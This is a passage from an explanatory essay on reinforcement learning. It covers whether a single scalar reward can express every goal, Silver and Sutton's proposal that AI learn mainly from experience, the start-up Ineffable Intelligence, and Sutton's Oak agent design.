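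The result is conditional, so it neither affirms nor refutes Sutton's hypothesis. The theorem proves that the hypothesis holds if every genuine goal meets the five conditions, and any genuine goal that breaks one of them is a counterexample. The theorem doesn't settle whether such a goal exists, but people who disagree about the hypothesis can use it to identify which condition they disagree about.

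The fifth condition matters only if the reward must depend on the latest event alone. Researchers call such a reward *Markov*. If the reward may depend on the whole history, the first four conditions are enough, because each event can then pay the change it makes to the value of the history so far:

r(t, given h) = u(h, then t) − u(h)

Suppose a day with two different meals is worth 1, a day with the same meal twice is worth 0, and lunch alone is worth 0. Then lunch gets no reward, and dinner gets a reward of 1 if it differs from lunch. Bowling and colleagues warn that basing rewards on past events in this way generally requires a complete memory of the past, which may be more than any real agent or observer can manage. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) gives conditions for preferences that depend on the full history, as a basis for replacing that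 history with a smaller summary.

The memory can be outside the agent. Bowling and colleagues extend their theorem to cases where a designer has the goal and works out the reward from their own observations, which may include more than the agent sees. For example, a homeowner who remembers lunch could score the robot's dinner even if the robot doesn't remember lunch.

### A task that no Markov reward can express

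Two years earlier, David Abel and his co-authors had studied Markov rewards in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*. They imagine a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind and must convey it to a learning agent, Bob, through rewards alone. Alice can specify the task by listing the policies she would accept, ranking some policies above others, or ranking *trajectories*, which are records of a fixed number of steps. Ranking trajectories lets her ask for things like "reach the goal within thirty steps, or at least the halfway point within twenty".

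For each of the three ways, Abel and his co-authors proved that there are tasks that no Markov reward can express. One is to keep moving in the same direction on a grid, whichever direction that is. The smallest interesting one has two states and two actions, and the agent must choose a different action in each state. Lunch and dinner can again stand for the two states. Let soup and salad pay a and b at lunch, and c and d at dinner. The four possible menus then pay:

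- soup, then salad: a + d
- salad, then soup: b + c
- soup twice: a + c
- salad twice: b + d

The rewards for the two varied menus add up to a + b + c + d, and so do the rewards for the two repetitive ones. The varied menus therefore can't each earn more reward than either repetitive one, whatever the four numbers are. Discounting dinner doesn't help, since it only rescales c and d. But if the robot's state at dinner includes what it served for lunch, a reward of 1 for serving something different solves the problem. Bowling and colleagues mention a follow-up by Abel's group that also resolves this kind of counterexample by constructing a richer state.

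A second kind of counterexample concerns situations that never arise. Alice might accept only a robot that would behave well in the cellar, even if it never goes there. No reward can distinguish two policies that produce the same events. Bowling and colleagues exclude such tasks by assumption, because they define goals by outcomes. They also object that if a goal is simply a list of approved behaviour, an agent has little use for intelligence except to carry it out. Still, people care about what someone *would* have done, so the assumption is a real restriction on what counts as a goal.

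To test how common inexpressible tasks are, Abel and his co-authors wrote algorithms that determine whether a suitable Markov reward exists and, if so, find it. They ran these on randomly chosen sets of acceptable policies in tiny environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets were inexpressible, and the share grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. Inexpressible tasks therefore aren't confined to a few contrived examples. But the experiments are weak evidence of how often people's actual goals are inexpressible, since few people would want a random set of policies.

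Another of their theorems shows that a task can be expressible in each of two environments without any single reward expressing it in both. This result matters more for an agent that is meant to be general, because its designer may need to know where it will work before writing its reward.

### Conflicting objectives

In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Peter Vamplew and eleven co-authors object to using a single number as the reward. An animal has to balance hunger, thirst, pain and the need for company, and a self-driving car has to balance speed, energy use and the safety of everyone nearby. They argue that an agent should receive a *vector* of rewards, a list with one number for each objective, together with a rule for weighing them. They also think vector rewards would be safer.

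Silver and colleagues had anticipated the point, writing that a single reward "can represent weighted combinations of objectives". Sutton went further. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley report in *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI* that he told them after a talk in 2015 that "there is no such thing as a multiobjective problem". He is right when the weights are fixed. *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) notes that maximising a fixed weighted sum of several rewards is equivalent to ordinary RL with that sum as the reward.

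Vamplew and his co-authors reply that weighted sums miss some good compromises. Suppose a robot cooks for two flatmates, Ana and Ben. It can make Ana's favourites, which score (10, 0), Ben's favourites, which score (0, 10), or a dull meal that both can eat, which scores (4, 4). Give Ana's score a weight of w and Ben's a weight of 1 − w. The three options are then worth 10w, 10(1 − w) and 4. At least one of the weights must be a half or more, so the better of the first two options is worth at least 5, and no choice of weights selects the shared meal.

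The robot could also toss a coin between the first two options. On average this scores (5, 5), which beats the shared meal for both flatmates, but on any one evening one of them gets nothing. To favour balance, the household might use the lower of the two flatmates' scores. It then has to decide whether to take the lower score each evening and average the results, or to average each flatmate's scores first and then take the lower average.

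| Option | Score for Ana and Ben | Equal weights | Lower score each evening, then averaged | Lower of the two average scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's favourites | (10, 0) | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben's favourites | (0, 10) | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Shared meal | (4, 4) | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Coin toss | (5, 5) on average | 5 | 0 | 5 |

Scoring each evening separately and then averaging the scores selects the shared meal, while averaging the outcomes before scoring them selects the coin toss. Vamplew and Foale (2026), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment*, explain that the first method suits tasks where every run must be balanced, and the second suits policies that will run many times. A household that eats together all year might reasonably choose the coin toss, while one cooking for a single birthday party might prefer the shared meal.

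### Where memory helps and where it doesn't

The household can turn the rule that selects the shared meal into a single reward, but not a Markov one. Suppose the robot cooks for Ana for four steps and then for Ben for four, and each step earns one point for the person it cooks for. The lower score at every step is 0, so adding up the lower scores gives 0, although the evening ends at (4, 4). The reward therefore has to depend on the running totals. Under the formula for rewards that depend on history, the reward for each step is the amount it adds to the lower total: 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1. These rewards add up to 4, which matches the lower final total, and the robot only has to remember the two running totals.

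When chance is involved, the agent needs to know its reward totals so far to choose well. In an example from Vamplew and Foale, the first step gives a reward of (4, 0) or (0, 4) at random, and the agent then chooses which of the two to add. An agent that remembers the first reward adds the other one, finishing at (4, 4) and scoring 4 every time. An agent without that memory guesses wrong half the time and averages 2.

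They point out a practical consequence that earlier researchers had missed. An ordinary RL agent no longer needs rewards once it has finished learning, but this one must keep receiving them, or good estimates of them, after it is deployed. If its estimates give only the average of the first reward, (2, 2), it has to guess again, and it would do better to take another route that reliably gives (3, 3).

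Risk aversion can work the same way. Bowling and colleagues describe an agent that first receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses between 0 and 1, with a penalty for variance in its total. Always choosing 1 gives totals of 1 or 2, with an average of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25. Choosing the opposite of the first payment always gives a total of 1. If the penalty is more than 2 per unit of variance, the second policy is better, but the agent has to remember the first payment to follow it. Bowling and colleagues trace this failure to the fifth condition, so a richer state fixes it.

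Adding memory does not solve the case of the household that prefers the coin toss. Under any single reward, the expected return from the toss is the average of the returns from its two sides, which cannot exceed the larger of them. A reward can therefore make the toss as good as the fixed options, but never better than both. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) applies this to animals. An animal with many drives can still fit the reward hypothesis, because a fixed function can combine the drives and the animal's state can include whatever changes their weights. But an animal that wants food while keeping its risk below a limit may do best by choosing at random whether to forage, with equal odds, whereas any single reward can be maximised without randomness.

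A defender of the reward hypothesis could describe the outcomes in more detail. "Ben went without after a fair toss" and "Ben went without because the robot favours Ana" are different histories if the robot observes the coin, so the reward could be higher for the first. This answer works well where people care about a fair procedure. It doesn't work for the limit on average noise, because that average includes evenings that could have happened but didn't, which no record of one evening contains. And if the defender can add as much detail as they like, a reward can express almost anything, so the hypothesis no longer rules much out.

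### Goals that come strictly first

*Scalar reward is not enough* also points to strict rankings, in which any improvement in the first objective outweighs every possible improvement in the second. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) analyse a case they call "safety first", in which one outcome is so bad that nothing could justify even the smallest chance of it. They prove that such preferences, which violate continuity, require two numbers. The agent first compares the probabilities of staying safe, and considers expected reward only if they are equal.

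A large penalty for a house fire won't make the kitchen robot reject every plan that raises the risk of one. Suppose the robot loses a million points if there is a fire. A plan that raises the chance of fire by one in ten million then lowers its expected score by 0.1 points, so the robot will accept the plan for any gain above 0.1. A larger penalty lowers the risk the robot will accept for that gain, but never to zero.

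In practice the gap may not matter much. Shakerinava and colleagues note that a simpler single reward may be enough when the environment is known and fixed. Suppose the robot has a limited set of plans, any two with different fire risks differ by at least one in a thousand, and no plan earns over 100 points more than another. Then a penalty of more than 100,000 points for a fire always gives the safer plan the higher expected reward. They also accept that objectives that can never be traded off may be rare. Hardly any household would want a robot that truly put fire safety first, because it would never light the stove if it could serve a cold meal at even slightly less risk.

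Putting priorities into one number is also easy to get wrong. *EvoIdeator* (2026), a method for training a model to produce scientific ideas, grades each idea on five primary criteria and four secondary ones. The reward counts only the primary criteria if the idea meets at least four of them, and all nine criteria otherwise. An idea that meets three primary criteria and all four secondary ones therefore earns 7, while an idea that meets all five primary criteria earns 5. The method is meant to put the primary criteria first, but an idea that meets fewer of them can earn a higher reward.

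### Does an agent have to choose in the end?

The most common reply to Vamplew and his co-authors is that an agent can take only one action at a time, so however many objectives it has, it must already have some way of comparing them. Vamplew and colleagues accept much of this. The agent they propose also combines its vector of rewards into a single number, but it does so internally, after receiving the rewards separately. Much of the disagreement is therefore about where the rewards are combined.

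An agent that sees only the combined number can't tell which objective it did badly on, and if the household's priorities change, it has to learn a new policy from new rewards. If it sees a separate number for each objective, it can learn in advance how to act under many priorities. The same problem affects language models trained on human rankings, because a single learned score can mix up separate criteria (*LEMUR*, 2026). These are good reasons to prefer vectors, but they don't show that a single number can't express the goal.

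The reply also shows less than it seems to, because the need to choose guarantees at most a ranking of the available options. Expressing that ranking as an expected sum of rewards requires the further assumptions of independence and continuity. A household that tosses a coin or keeps to a limit on average noise has made a choice, but it does not rank its policies by the average of some score for each evening, as Sutton's hypothesis requires.

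Biology gives some support to both sides. *Scalar reward is not enough* argues that animals have no single reward, because the relative value of food and water changes with hunger and thirst. But a single reward that depends on the animal's state can account for those changes, so this is only weak evidence that one number can't express every goal. The same paper accepts that evolution selects for one thing, reproductive success, and that an agent maximising a single reward could in theory develop several internal rewards. It recommends that designers build these in rather than wait for them to develop.

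### How much of the larger claim survives

Few researchers now defend the reward hypothesis for Markov rewards without conditions. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, list ten other formal languages for goals and rate eight as more expressive than Markov reward. Their list includes constraints, strict rankings and temporal logic, which can state requirements such as "always" and "eventually". But *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that temporal logic and Markov reward can each express orderings of policies that the other cannot. Temporal logic is limited partly because a formula often only sorts policies into those that satisfy it and those that don't. Abel and Ho add that Markov reward has a practical advantage, since it lets an agent work out values one step at a time.

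The counterexamples weaken the reward-is-enough hypothesis much less. It requires that maximising some rewards calls for perception, memory, language and the other abilities that make up intelligence, but it doesn't require a reward for every goal. If an agent became intelligent by maximising a reward for collecting pebbles, it would still be intelligent even if nobody could write a reward for keeping average noise below a limit. The hypothesis also doesn't require Markov rewards. In the 2021 paper, the environment produces the reward, and an environment can store running totals or past events, such as what was served for lunch. So counterexamples that can be fixed by adding memory don't count against the hypothesis.

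To damage the hypothesis, a critic would need to identify an ability that could arise only from goals a single number cannot express. *Scalar reward is not enough* suggests one. It accepts that a single reward can lead to learning, imitation and basic language, but argues that sophisticated language is more likely to come from agents with several objectives, such as a speaker who wants to persuade someone without losing their trust. But a single long-term reward already gives the speaker a reason to protect that trust if they will need the same listener again.

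Bowling and colleagues draw from Sutton and McCarthy the argument that solving reinforcement learning would be enough for AI, because every goal can be expressed as a reward. Goals with limits on averages or absolute priorities, if genuine, weaken this argument more seriously, because a perfect reward maximiser could then pursue most goals exactly but some only approximately. For absolute priorities the approximation can be very close, and a designer who knows the environment can often make it exact. Limits on averages are harder, because the best policy may have to randomise in particular proportions, and no single reward gives an agent a reason to prefer those proportions to all others.

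## The proposal that AI should learn mainly from its own experience

An agent with a well-chosen reward still needs data to learn from. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (April 2025), Silver and Sutton argued that most of this data should come from the agent's own interaction with its environment. They expect this experience to become the main way AI improves, and the amount of it to eventually far exceed the human data that today's systems use.

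In "Welcome to the Era of Experience", David Silver and Richard Sutton grant that imitating people has worked well, since a single language model can write poetry, solve physics problems and summarise legal documents. But they think that in mathematics, coding and science, developers have already used most of the data that could still improve a strong system, or soon will. Human data also lacks discoveries that nobody has made yet, such as proofs of new theorems.

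Silver and Sutton see a separate problem with human judges. In preference training, a person picks the better of two answers without seeing what either would lead to. Suppose a health assistant suggests an odd exercise plan that would work better than the usual one, but the expert rating it prefers the usual one. Training then makes the odd plan less likely, and further ratings from the same expert reinforce the mistake. Silver and Sutton say that relying on such judgements usually puts an "impenetrable ceiling" on what the agent can achieve.

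They overstate this when they write that such agents "cannot go beyond existing human knowledge". A mathematician can often check a proof that she could not have found herself. The agents are therefore limited to what judges can recognise as good, which includes more than the judges already know. This limit is most restrictive for ideas like the exercise plan, whose quality becomes clear only when somebody tries them.

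### Four changes

Conversations with language models are mostly short, and little carries over from one to the next. Silver and Sutton want an agent to keep learning from one long stream of observations and actions, as an animal does. In their example, a health assistant would connect to a user's wearable devices, follow their sleep, activity and diet for months, and change its advice based on what worked. It could also accept a short-term setback, such as a week of sore legs, for the sake of a long-term goal.

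Under this proposal, developers could no longer train a model once and leave it unchanged. However, Silver and Sutton count any adaptation as learning, even when a model's network stays fixed and the model only adjusts to feedback in the text it is reading. Progress has been slow. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, expects superintelligence by 2030 but says that today's models still lack basic learning abilities, which makes them less productive.

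The second change concerns what agents can do and observe. A chatbot receives and returns text, whereas an animal communicates with the same body it uses for everything else. Silver and Sutton want agents that can read environmental sensors, operate a telescope or move a robotic arm in a laboratory. On a computer, an agent might use the same screens as a person, which makes it easier to work with, or it might run code and call other programs directly. Either way, it can collect data that nobody wrote down and find strategies that no person would have tried. Agents that operate a computer screen were prototypes when the essay appeared, and developers such as the K2-Horizon team now train their models to use software tools.

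Silver and Sutton also want *grounded* rewards, which measure the consequences of an action. An expert who reads a cake recipe and predicts that the cake will be good is prejudging it, whereas someone who eats the cake and says it was tasty is reporting a consequence. A grounded reward can therefore come from a person. Other grounded rewards would need no one's opinion. A language tutor could use exam results, and an agent looking for stronger materials could use measurements of tensile strength. Grounded rewards would change who decides what counts as good work, since a plan that every expert dislikes could still earn a high reward if it succeeds.

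Finally, Silver and Sutton want agents to plan and reason in ways that people do not. Language models now reason by writing out steps in words, often after training on human examples, and Silver and Sutton think it very unlikely that human language is the best medium for thought. They also worry that agents will inherit human errors. An agent trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, and one trained on reasoning from 300 years ago might have used Newton's mechanics. People moved past these explanations by testing them against the world, and an agent would have to do the same.

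One way to do this is with a world model. Before recommending a local gym or a health podcast, the assistant would predict how each suggestion would affect the user's heart rate and sleep, and choose the one with the better predicted effect. It would then compare the prediction with what happened and correct the model. Silver and Sutton leave room for language models in this process, to propose actions or help simulate their results. They admit that an agent that thinks in its own way may be harder for people to interpret.

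### How a user would steer the reward

If almost anything can serve as a reward, somebody has to choose. An agent could maximise steps walked or exam marks, but people want an assistant that will work towards whatever goal they name. Silver and Sutton therefore sketch a two-level reward, which they call bi-level optimisation. For a fitness assistant it would work like this:

1. The user states a goal, such as "improve my fitness".
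2. Devices measure signals such as heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken.
3. A neural network, the reward function, uses the goal to select and combine these signals into a single number.
4. The agent learns to maximise the total of that number over time.
5. The user reports how satisfied they are, and further training adjusts the reward function in response.

Steps 4 and 5 then repeat. A weighted sum can replace the network in an example. Suppose the assistant is considering three plans, and the reward at first gives equal weight to daily steps (in thousands), hours of sleep a night and the fall in resting heart rate.

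| Plan | Steps (thousands) | Sleep (hours) | Fall in heart rate | Reward with equal weights | Reward with sleep × 4 | Reward with steps × 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dawn runs | 14 | 5.5 | 3 | 22.5 | 39 | 8.5 |
| Evening walks | 9 | 7.5 | 2 | 18.5 | 41 | 9.5 |
| Swimming | 2 | 7.5 | 3 | 12.5 | 35 | 10.5 |

With equal weights, the agent recommends dawn runs. The user tries them, feels exhausted and rates the plan 3 out of 10. Sleep may matter more to this user than its weight in the reward function reflects, and multiplying that weight by four makes evening walks the best plan. Or the user may never have cared about steps, and dropping them from the reward function makes swimming the best plan. Both changes fit the complaint equally well, so the system needs reports on more plans to determine which is right.

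In symbols, let θ (theta) stand for the weights:

θ* = arg max(θ) F(π_θ), where π_θ = arg max(π) J(π, θ)

J(π, θ) is the expected return of policy π when the reward function uses the weights θ, and π_θ is the policy that maximises this return. F is the user feedback that π_θ would receive. The agent works on the right-hand part, finding a good policy for the current reward. The outer search is for the reward whose best policy gets the best user feedback.

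This approach is attractive because it requires very little input from the user. A watch that records heart rate once a minute takes 10,080 readings between weekly satisfaction reports. Silver and Sutton conclude that a small amount of human data could support a large amount of learning without human help.

But the reward function also has to connect the user's request to the relevant signals. If someone asks to get fitter, a network with no prior knowledge would have no basis for linking that goal to heart rate. It could try to learn the link from satisfaction reports, but with thousands of possible signals and one report a week, this would take far too long. A language model has already learned the link because people have written about it so often. A network that starts with this knowledge therefore depends on much more human data than the weekly reports.

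### What remains of "reward alone"

"Reward is enough" (2021) suggested that even a reward for collecting round pebbles could be enough to produce general intelligence. Silver and Sutton still think that a single measured signal may be enough if an agent optimises it very effectively. But they now also want an assistant that people can steer, and they concede that one fixed reward does not seem to provide that.

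The emphasis has also moved from reward to experience. In slides for the Deep RL Course, Sutton presents reward as one of four steps by which AI has "reluctantly" moved towards experience. The other three steps are to build agents that have experience, to describe an agent's situation in terms of its experience, and to treat knowledge as the ability to predict experience.

If "reward alone" means that an agent has no objective except reward, the idea still holds. Silver and Sutton suggest in a footnote that the user's feedback can be treated as the agent's single overall reward. The agent would then build the adjustable reward itself to earn better feedback, much as hunger serves an animal's survival. The fitness assistant would still be maximising the user's feedback, even though its weights may change every week.

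The idea is much weaker if it means that an agent learns only from its own experience. Silver and Sutton define experience broadly enough that a dog learns entirely from it, even though people are part of that experience. However, their leading example of the new era doesn't meet even this definition. AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind program that proves theorems, started with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians and then generated a hundred million more. Its developers supplied the human proofs as training data, so the program did not come across them while acting in an environment. Its own proofs outnumber the human ones by a thousand to one, but this ratio doesn't show how far it would have got without them.

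The essay is more moderate than its title might suggest. It proposes building on current technology, including language models, to make agents that learn *mainly* from experience.

### Why language models overtook simulators

Silver and Sutton also have to explain why most developers turned away from RL if it is so powerful. From the 1990s to the early 2020s, RL programs matched or beat people at backgammon, Go, chess, poker, StarCraft II and the racing game Gran Turismo, and others learned to manipulate a Rubik's cube or manage data-centre cooling. But these programs learned mostly in simulators with one precisely defined reward, and their methods did not carry over to open-ended problems. Planning a wedding, for example, involves many aims and has no clear measure of success like a win in Go.

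Human text offered a way around this because it contains examples of many kinds of tasks. Models trained on it became far more general than any game-playing program, and they made several older techniques seem unnecessary. Developers had less use for learned value functions because human raters judged the answers, and less use for exploration because the models had already learned from text how people solve problems. Since the models reasoned in words, they also seemed to have less need for world models, or for methods of planning in large steps, such as "get to the airport", instead of one movement at a time.

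Silver and Sutton argue that developers lost something valuable when they gave up an agent's ability to discover things for itself. AlphaZero, for example, had found new strategies in chess and Go that changed how people play. Silver also contrasts AlphaGo and AlphaZero with language models on this point in the Google DeepMind podcast episode *Is Human Data Enough?* (2025).

This history is a problem for the learning conjecture, because decades of reinforcement learning produced specialised systems, and general ones came from training on human data. A defender can reply that the simulators were too narrow to produce general systems, but then the successes in games aren't evidence for the conjecture either.

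### Is human data nearly exhausted?

Silver and Sutton say that useful human data is close to running out and that progress from supervised learning alone is "demonstrably slowing". They give no figures or references for either claim.

The K2-Horizon team's heavy use of synthetic text is consistent with a shortage of good text but does not prove one, because rewriting can also make existing text cleaner or easier to learn from. Synthetic data may also be a poor remedy for a shortage. Silver and Sutton expect an improving agent to outgrow any fixed method of generating data. Sutton goes further in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, where he and his former student Khurram Javed call synthetic data "a big mistake".

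Other researchers are less worried about data. In the essay *What comes after AGI?* (2026), Genewein, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, still lists scaling up models and data as one of four routes to superintelligence, along with new technical paradigms, better coordination between agents, and AI that improves itself. In the Forethought podcast *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), Tom Davidson argues that data bottlenecks would not stop AI from rapidly improving its own algorithms. According to the same podcast, the matter is hard to settle because the relevant evidence is inside AI companies.

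Much of the recent improvement seems to come from practice, as the DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash team found with its own model, but none of this shows that pretraining has reached its limit. Silver and Sutton predicted a move in this direction, though the model had already learned from a vast amount of text before it began practising.

The case for learning from experience doesn't depend on a shortage of human text. Even unlimited text wouldn't contain the results of experiments that nobody has run, and an expert could still reject a good exercise plan.

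### Can the world supply the rewards?

Silver and Sutton say there will be "no shortage" of grounded signals, and they list dozens, including profit, exam results, hunger, energy use and likes. Many things can be measured, but it is harder to find measurements that arrive soon enough, cost little enough and depend clearly enough on the agent's actions for it to learn from them.

A computer can test code in seconds at almost no cost, and a failed test usually means that the code has a fault. This helps explain why developers have expanded reinforcement learning so quickly in programming and mathematics.

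Many of the essay's examples are much slower. Suppose a Spanish tutor makes one decision a day and discounts later rewards with γ = 0.99. An exam mark 90 days away counts for 40% of its full value, and one a year away for less than 3%. The designer can raise γ to 0.998, which keeps nearly half the value of the mark a year away, but the tutor still has to work out which of the 365 lessons affected the mark. A value function could help by estimating each week whether the student is on course. The tutor would then learn from these estimates between exams, but only exam results can show whether they are accurate.

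Time and the risk of harm limit how much an agent can try. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that a new drug needs real trials, which can't be completed overnight, and they see this delay as a possible brake on runaway self-improvement. The same delay would slow learning. An agent that tested treatments by trial and error would also harm patients, whereas a Go program can lose a million games without harming anyone.

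Ambiguous results may be the hardest to deal with. A user's resting heart rate might fall because of the new exercise plan or because they gave up coffee. Suppose one plan lowers it by 2 beats per minute more than another, while individual results vary for unrelated reasons with a standard deviation of 5 beats. About 50 people would have to follow each plan before the difference between the two averages was twice its standard error, a common threshold for taking a difference seriously. An assistant that learns from one user's stream has a sample of one. It could pool data from many users, but it would then learn what works on average, and much of the appeal of a personal stream is learning what works for that user.

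The essay's climate example is worse still. Silver and Sutton suggest that an agent meant to reduce global warming could base its reward on measured carbon dioxide levels. But every power station and forest on Earth affects those levels, so the effect of any one action would be undetectable. A single factory's emissions would be more informative, but someone would have to decide that they are the right thing to measure.

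Developers can avoid some of these delays with simulators, and Silver and Sutton propose rewarding the materials agent with measurements from one. The reward then arrives quickly, but it is only as accurate as the simulator, which people built from what they already know about materials. A material that is strong for reasons the simulator leaves out would score badly, just as an expert might underrate it.

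Developers still use judgement too for open-ended work. EvoIdeator's scores for scientific ideas are prejudgements, since nobody has run the experiments. But grounded rewards are easier to get for some open-ended tasks. If a poem is meant to please the reader, the reader's opinion is the consequence, and developers can ask for it within minutes.

The premise holds well for work that software can check and for results that a user notices quickly. It is much weaker for medicine, education and most of science, the fields where Silver and Sutton expect the largest benefits. In those fields an agent would have to rely heavily on predictions of distant results, so its progress would depend on how good its value function and world model were.

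### Ineffable Intelligence

Silver left Google DeepMind to pursue this programme at his own company, Ineffable Intelligence, in London. According to company records cited by Fortune (2026), the company was formed in November 2025 and Silver became a director on 16 January 2026.

Ineffable Intelligence raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5.1 billion, according to *Ineffable Intelligence Announces $1.1 Billion Seed Financing* (2026), a notice from Cooley, the law firm that advised the company. It was the largest seed round (the first large investment in a new company) that any European company had raised. Sequoia Capital and Lightspeed Venture Partners led the round, and Quartz (2026) lists Nvidia, Google and the British government's Sovereign AI Fund among the other investors. Cooley says the company's mission is to make "first contact with superintelligence" by building a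 "superlearner" that discovers all knowledge from its own experience.

When the chipmaker NVIDIA announced a partnership with the company in May, Silver said that researchers had largely solved the easier problem of AI, which is to build systems that know what people already know. He said the harder problem is to build systems that discover new knowledge for themselves. This argument does not depend on human data running out.

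Ineffable's method appears to be stricter than the 2025 essay. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, Sequoia partners Huang and Lin say that the system will have no pretraining and will learn everything from motor skills to intellectual breakthroughs through its own experience. The UK government's *UK backs company building breakthrough AI that can discover new knowledge* says only that the company's systems will not be limited to learning from existing data. If Huang and Lin are right, Ineffable has given up the head start that pretraining gave AlphaProof, and its system would come close to satisfying both meanings of "reward alone".

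According to the NVIDIA announcement, RL puts different demands on memory and on the connections between chips than pretraining does. Pretraining feeds a fixed dataset through a model, but an RL system has to act, observe, score the result and update itself in a tight loop, producing its data as it goes. Engineers from the two companies are therefore designing a system for RL together. They expect the training data to look quite unlike human language, and say it may require new kinds of model and new learning algorithms.

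In June the company chose Google Cloud to supply Nvidia's new Vera Rubin chips (Stanciuc, 2026, *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*), and Sovereign AI (2026) offers it access to Britain's largest AI supercomputers. In September it added six people it calls cofounders, four of them Silver's former colleagues at DeepMind (Kahn, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders’*). One is Junhyuk Oh, who runs its work on RL and has used AI to discover new RL algorithms. Another, Wojciech Czarnecki, has studied how groups of agents learn to compete and cooperate. An agent whose opponents keep improving always has something new to learn, which may partly make up for the lack of human examples.

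The company's use of simulation is harder to reconcile with the essay. NVIDIA describes models that learn "through simulation and experience", yet Silver and Sutton had argued that RL stalled because its successes in simulators did not carry over to the real world. Ineffable would need simulators much richer than any board game, and their builders would have to decide what to include, so human knowledge could enter through the environment even without human text. Sutton has taken a different view at Oak Lab, which he founded with Javed. They argue that the world is vastly more complex than any simulator, so an agent must keep correcting its approximations.

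Ineffable had released no paper, benchmark result or public demonstration by November 2026, according to FutureSearch's *In which domain will Ineffable Intelligence's first headline public result be* (2026), a page of forecasts about the company. The billion dollars shows that investors trust Silver's record, but not that the method works. FutureSearch reports that on a podcast in October 2026, Silver predicted strong evidence within a year, which at least gives outsiders a date by which to judge. He also said that the company intends to share the science it develops in simulation.

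## Oak, Sutton's design for an agent that never stops learning

Unlike Silver, Sutton has published the design he is working on. He calls it Oak, short for "options and knowledge". An *option* is a skill with a rule for when to stop, such as walking to the door and stopping there. The knowledge is a set of predictions about what each option will lead to. *The Alberta Plan for AI Research* (Sutton, Bowling and Pilarski, 2022) made Oak the eleventh of twelve steps for the following five to ten years.

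An Oak agent would start with no knowledge of any particular world and have no separate training phase. According to The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026), Sutton told an MIT audience that the core design might fit in about five pages of code. The agent would have to learn the rest from experience.

### One feature through the loop

A trip to the airport takes too many muscle movements to plan one at a time. In Oak, the agent would create its own larger steps and plan with them.

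Sutton, Machado and colleagues (2022), in *Reward-Respecting Subtasks for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested part of this process in a small simulated world with two rooms joined by a hallway one square wide. The agent starts in one room and earns +1 for reaching a goal in the other. Between the start and the hallway is a grey patch, where every step costs 1. The discount rate γ is 0.99. The full Oak loop would treat the hallway like this:

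1. *Learn a policy and a value function for the reward.* At first the agent wanders at random and estimates every square's value as zero.
2. *Construct features.* A feature is a number describing some aspect of the situation. Here it is 1 when the agent is in the hallway and 0 otherwise.
3. *Rank the features.* The hallway ranks highly if its value varies, for example because the other room sometimes holds something good. If its value never changed, the agent could learn it once and would have no need to plan.
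4. *Turn the best features into subtasks.* The subtask is to reach the hallway while collecting as much of the usual reward as possible.
5. *Learn an option for each subtask.* By trial and error, the agent learns a 12-step route around the grey patch. It also learns to stop when stopping is worth at least as much as going on.
6. *Learn a model of each option.* The model predicts that the option will take the agent from the start to the hallway in 12 steps, with no reward or penalty on the way.
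7. *Plan with the models.* The hallway is six steps from the goal, so its value is 0.99⁵, or 0.951. Twelve steps of discounting multiply that by 0.886, so the start has a value of 0.843. With the option, the agent can carry the hallway's value back to the start in one calculation instead of twelve.
8. *Discard what proves useless.* If the hallway option never helps in planning, the agent deletes it, along with its subtask and model, and tries another feature.

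In Oak, all eight steps would run at the same time for as long as the agent exists. The agent could build new features from old ones, and so move from simple skills to more complicated ones.

The experiment covered only steps 4 to 7, and ran them one after another. The researchers chose the hallway themselves and gave the agent one feature for each of the 72 squares. They used no neural network. The agent wandered for 50,000 steps to learn its models, although about 20,000 were enough for good planning. That is nearly 280 steps per square, a lot of experience for a world this small.

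Planning with the hallway option was much faster than planning with single movements. In a larger world with four rooms, where the agent's movements sometimes went astray, Sutton and colleagues compared their options with three other kinds. Planning was fastest with theirs, but planning with single movements alone eventually reached a slightly higher score. They caution that the score was the agent's own estimate of value, which can be too high, so the slightly higher score may mean little.

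### Many subtasks, one reward

The subtasks have objectives of their own, but each one includes the main reward. When an option stops, the subtask pays this amount:

z(s) = v(s) + (w̄ − w) × x(s)

Here v(s) is the agent's usual estimate of the value of situation s, and x(s) is the feature. The weight w is what the feature currently adds to the estimated value, and w̄ is a higher weight, close to the highest w has been. The agent therefore practises reaching the hallway as if the hallway were especially valuable at the moment.

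In the two-room world, v and w were both 0 and w̄ was 1, so stopping in the hallway gave a bonus of 1. The 12-step route around the patch was worth 0.99¹¹, or 0.895. A shorter route across the patch would lose about 1 for every grey square, so it wasn't worth taking. When the researchers raised w̄ to 100, the agent learned to go straight across, so the subtask "respects" the main reward only if the bonus is a sensible size.

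An agent with a reckless option need not act recklessly, because the planner compares that option with the alternatives and should reject it if its model correctly predicts the lost reward. Oak therefore fits the first reading of "reward alone", in which reward is the agent's only final objective.

Oak also explains why an agent might play. In his MIT lecture, Sutton showed a video of a baby going from toy to toy and trying to make a sound happen again. The sound brings the baby no obvious reward, but the practice builds skills that may be useful later. Sutton and colleagues would also let the agent combine skills, as a pianist plays several keys in a chord. A kitchen robot, for example, might carry a tray while keeping quiet.

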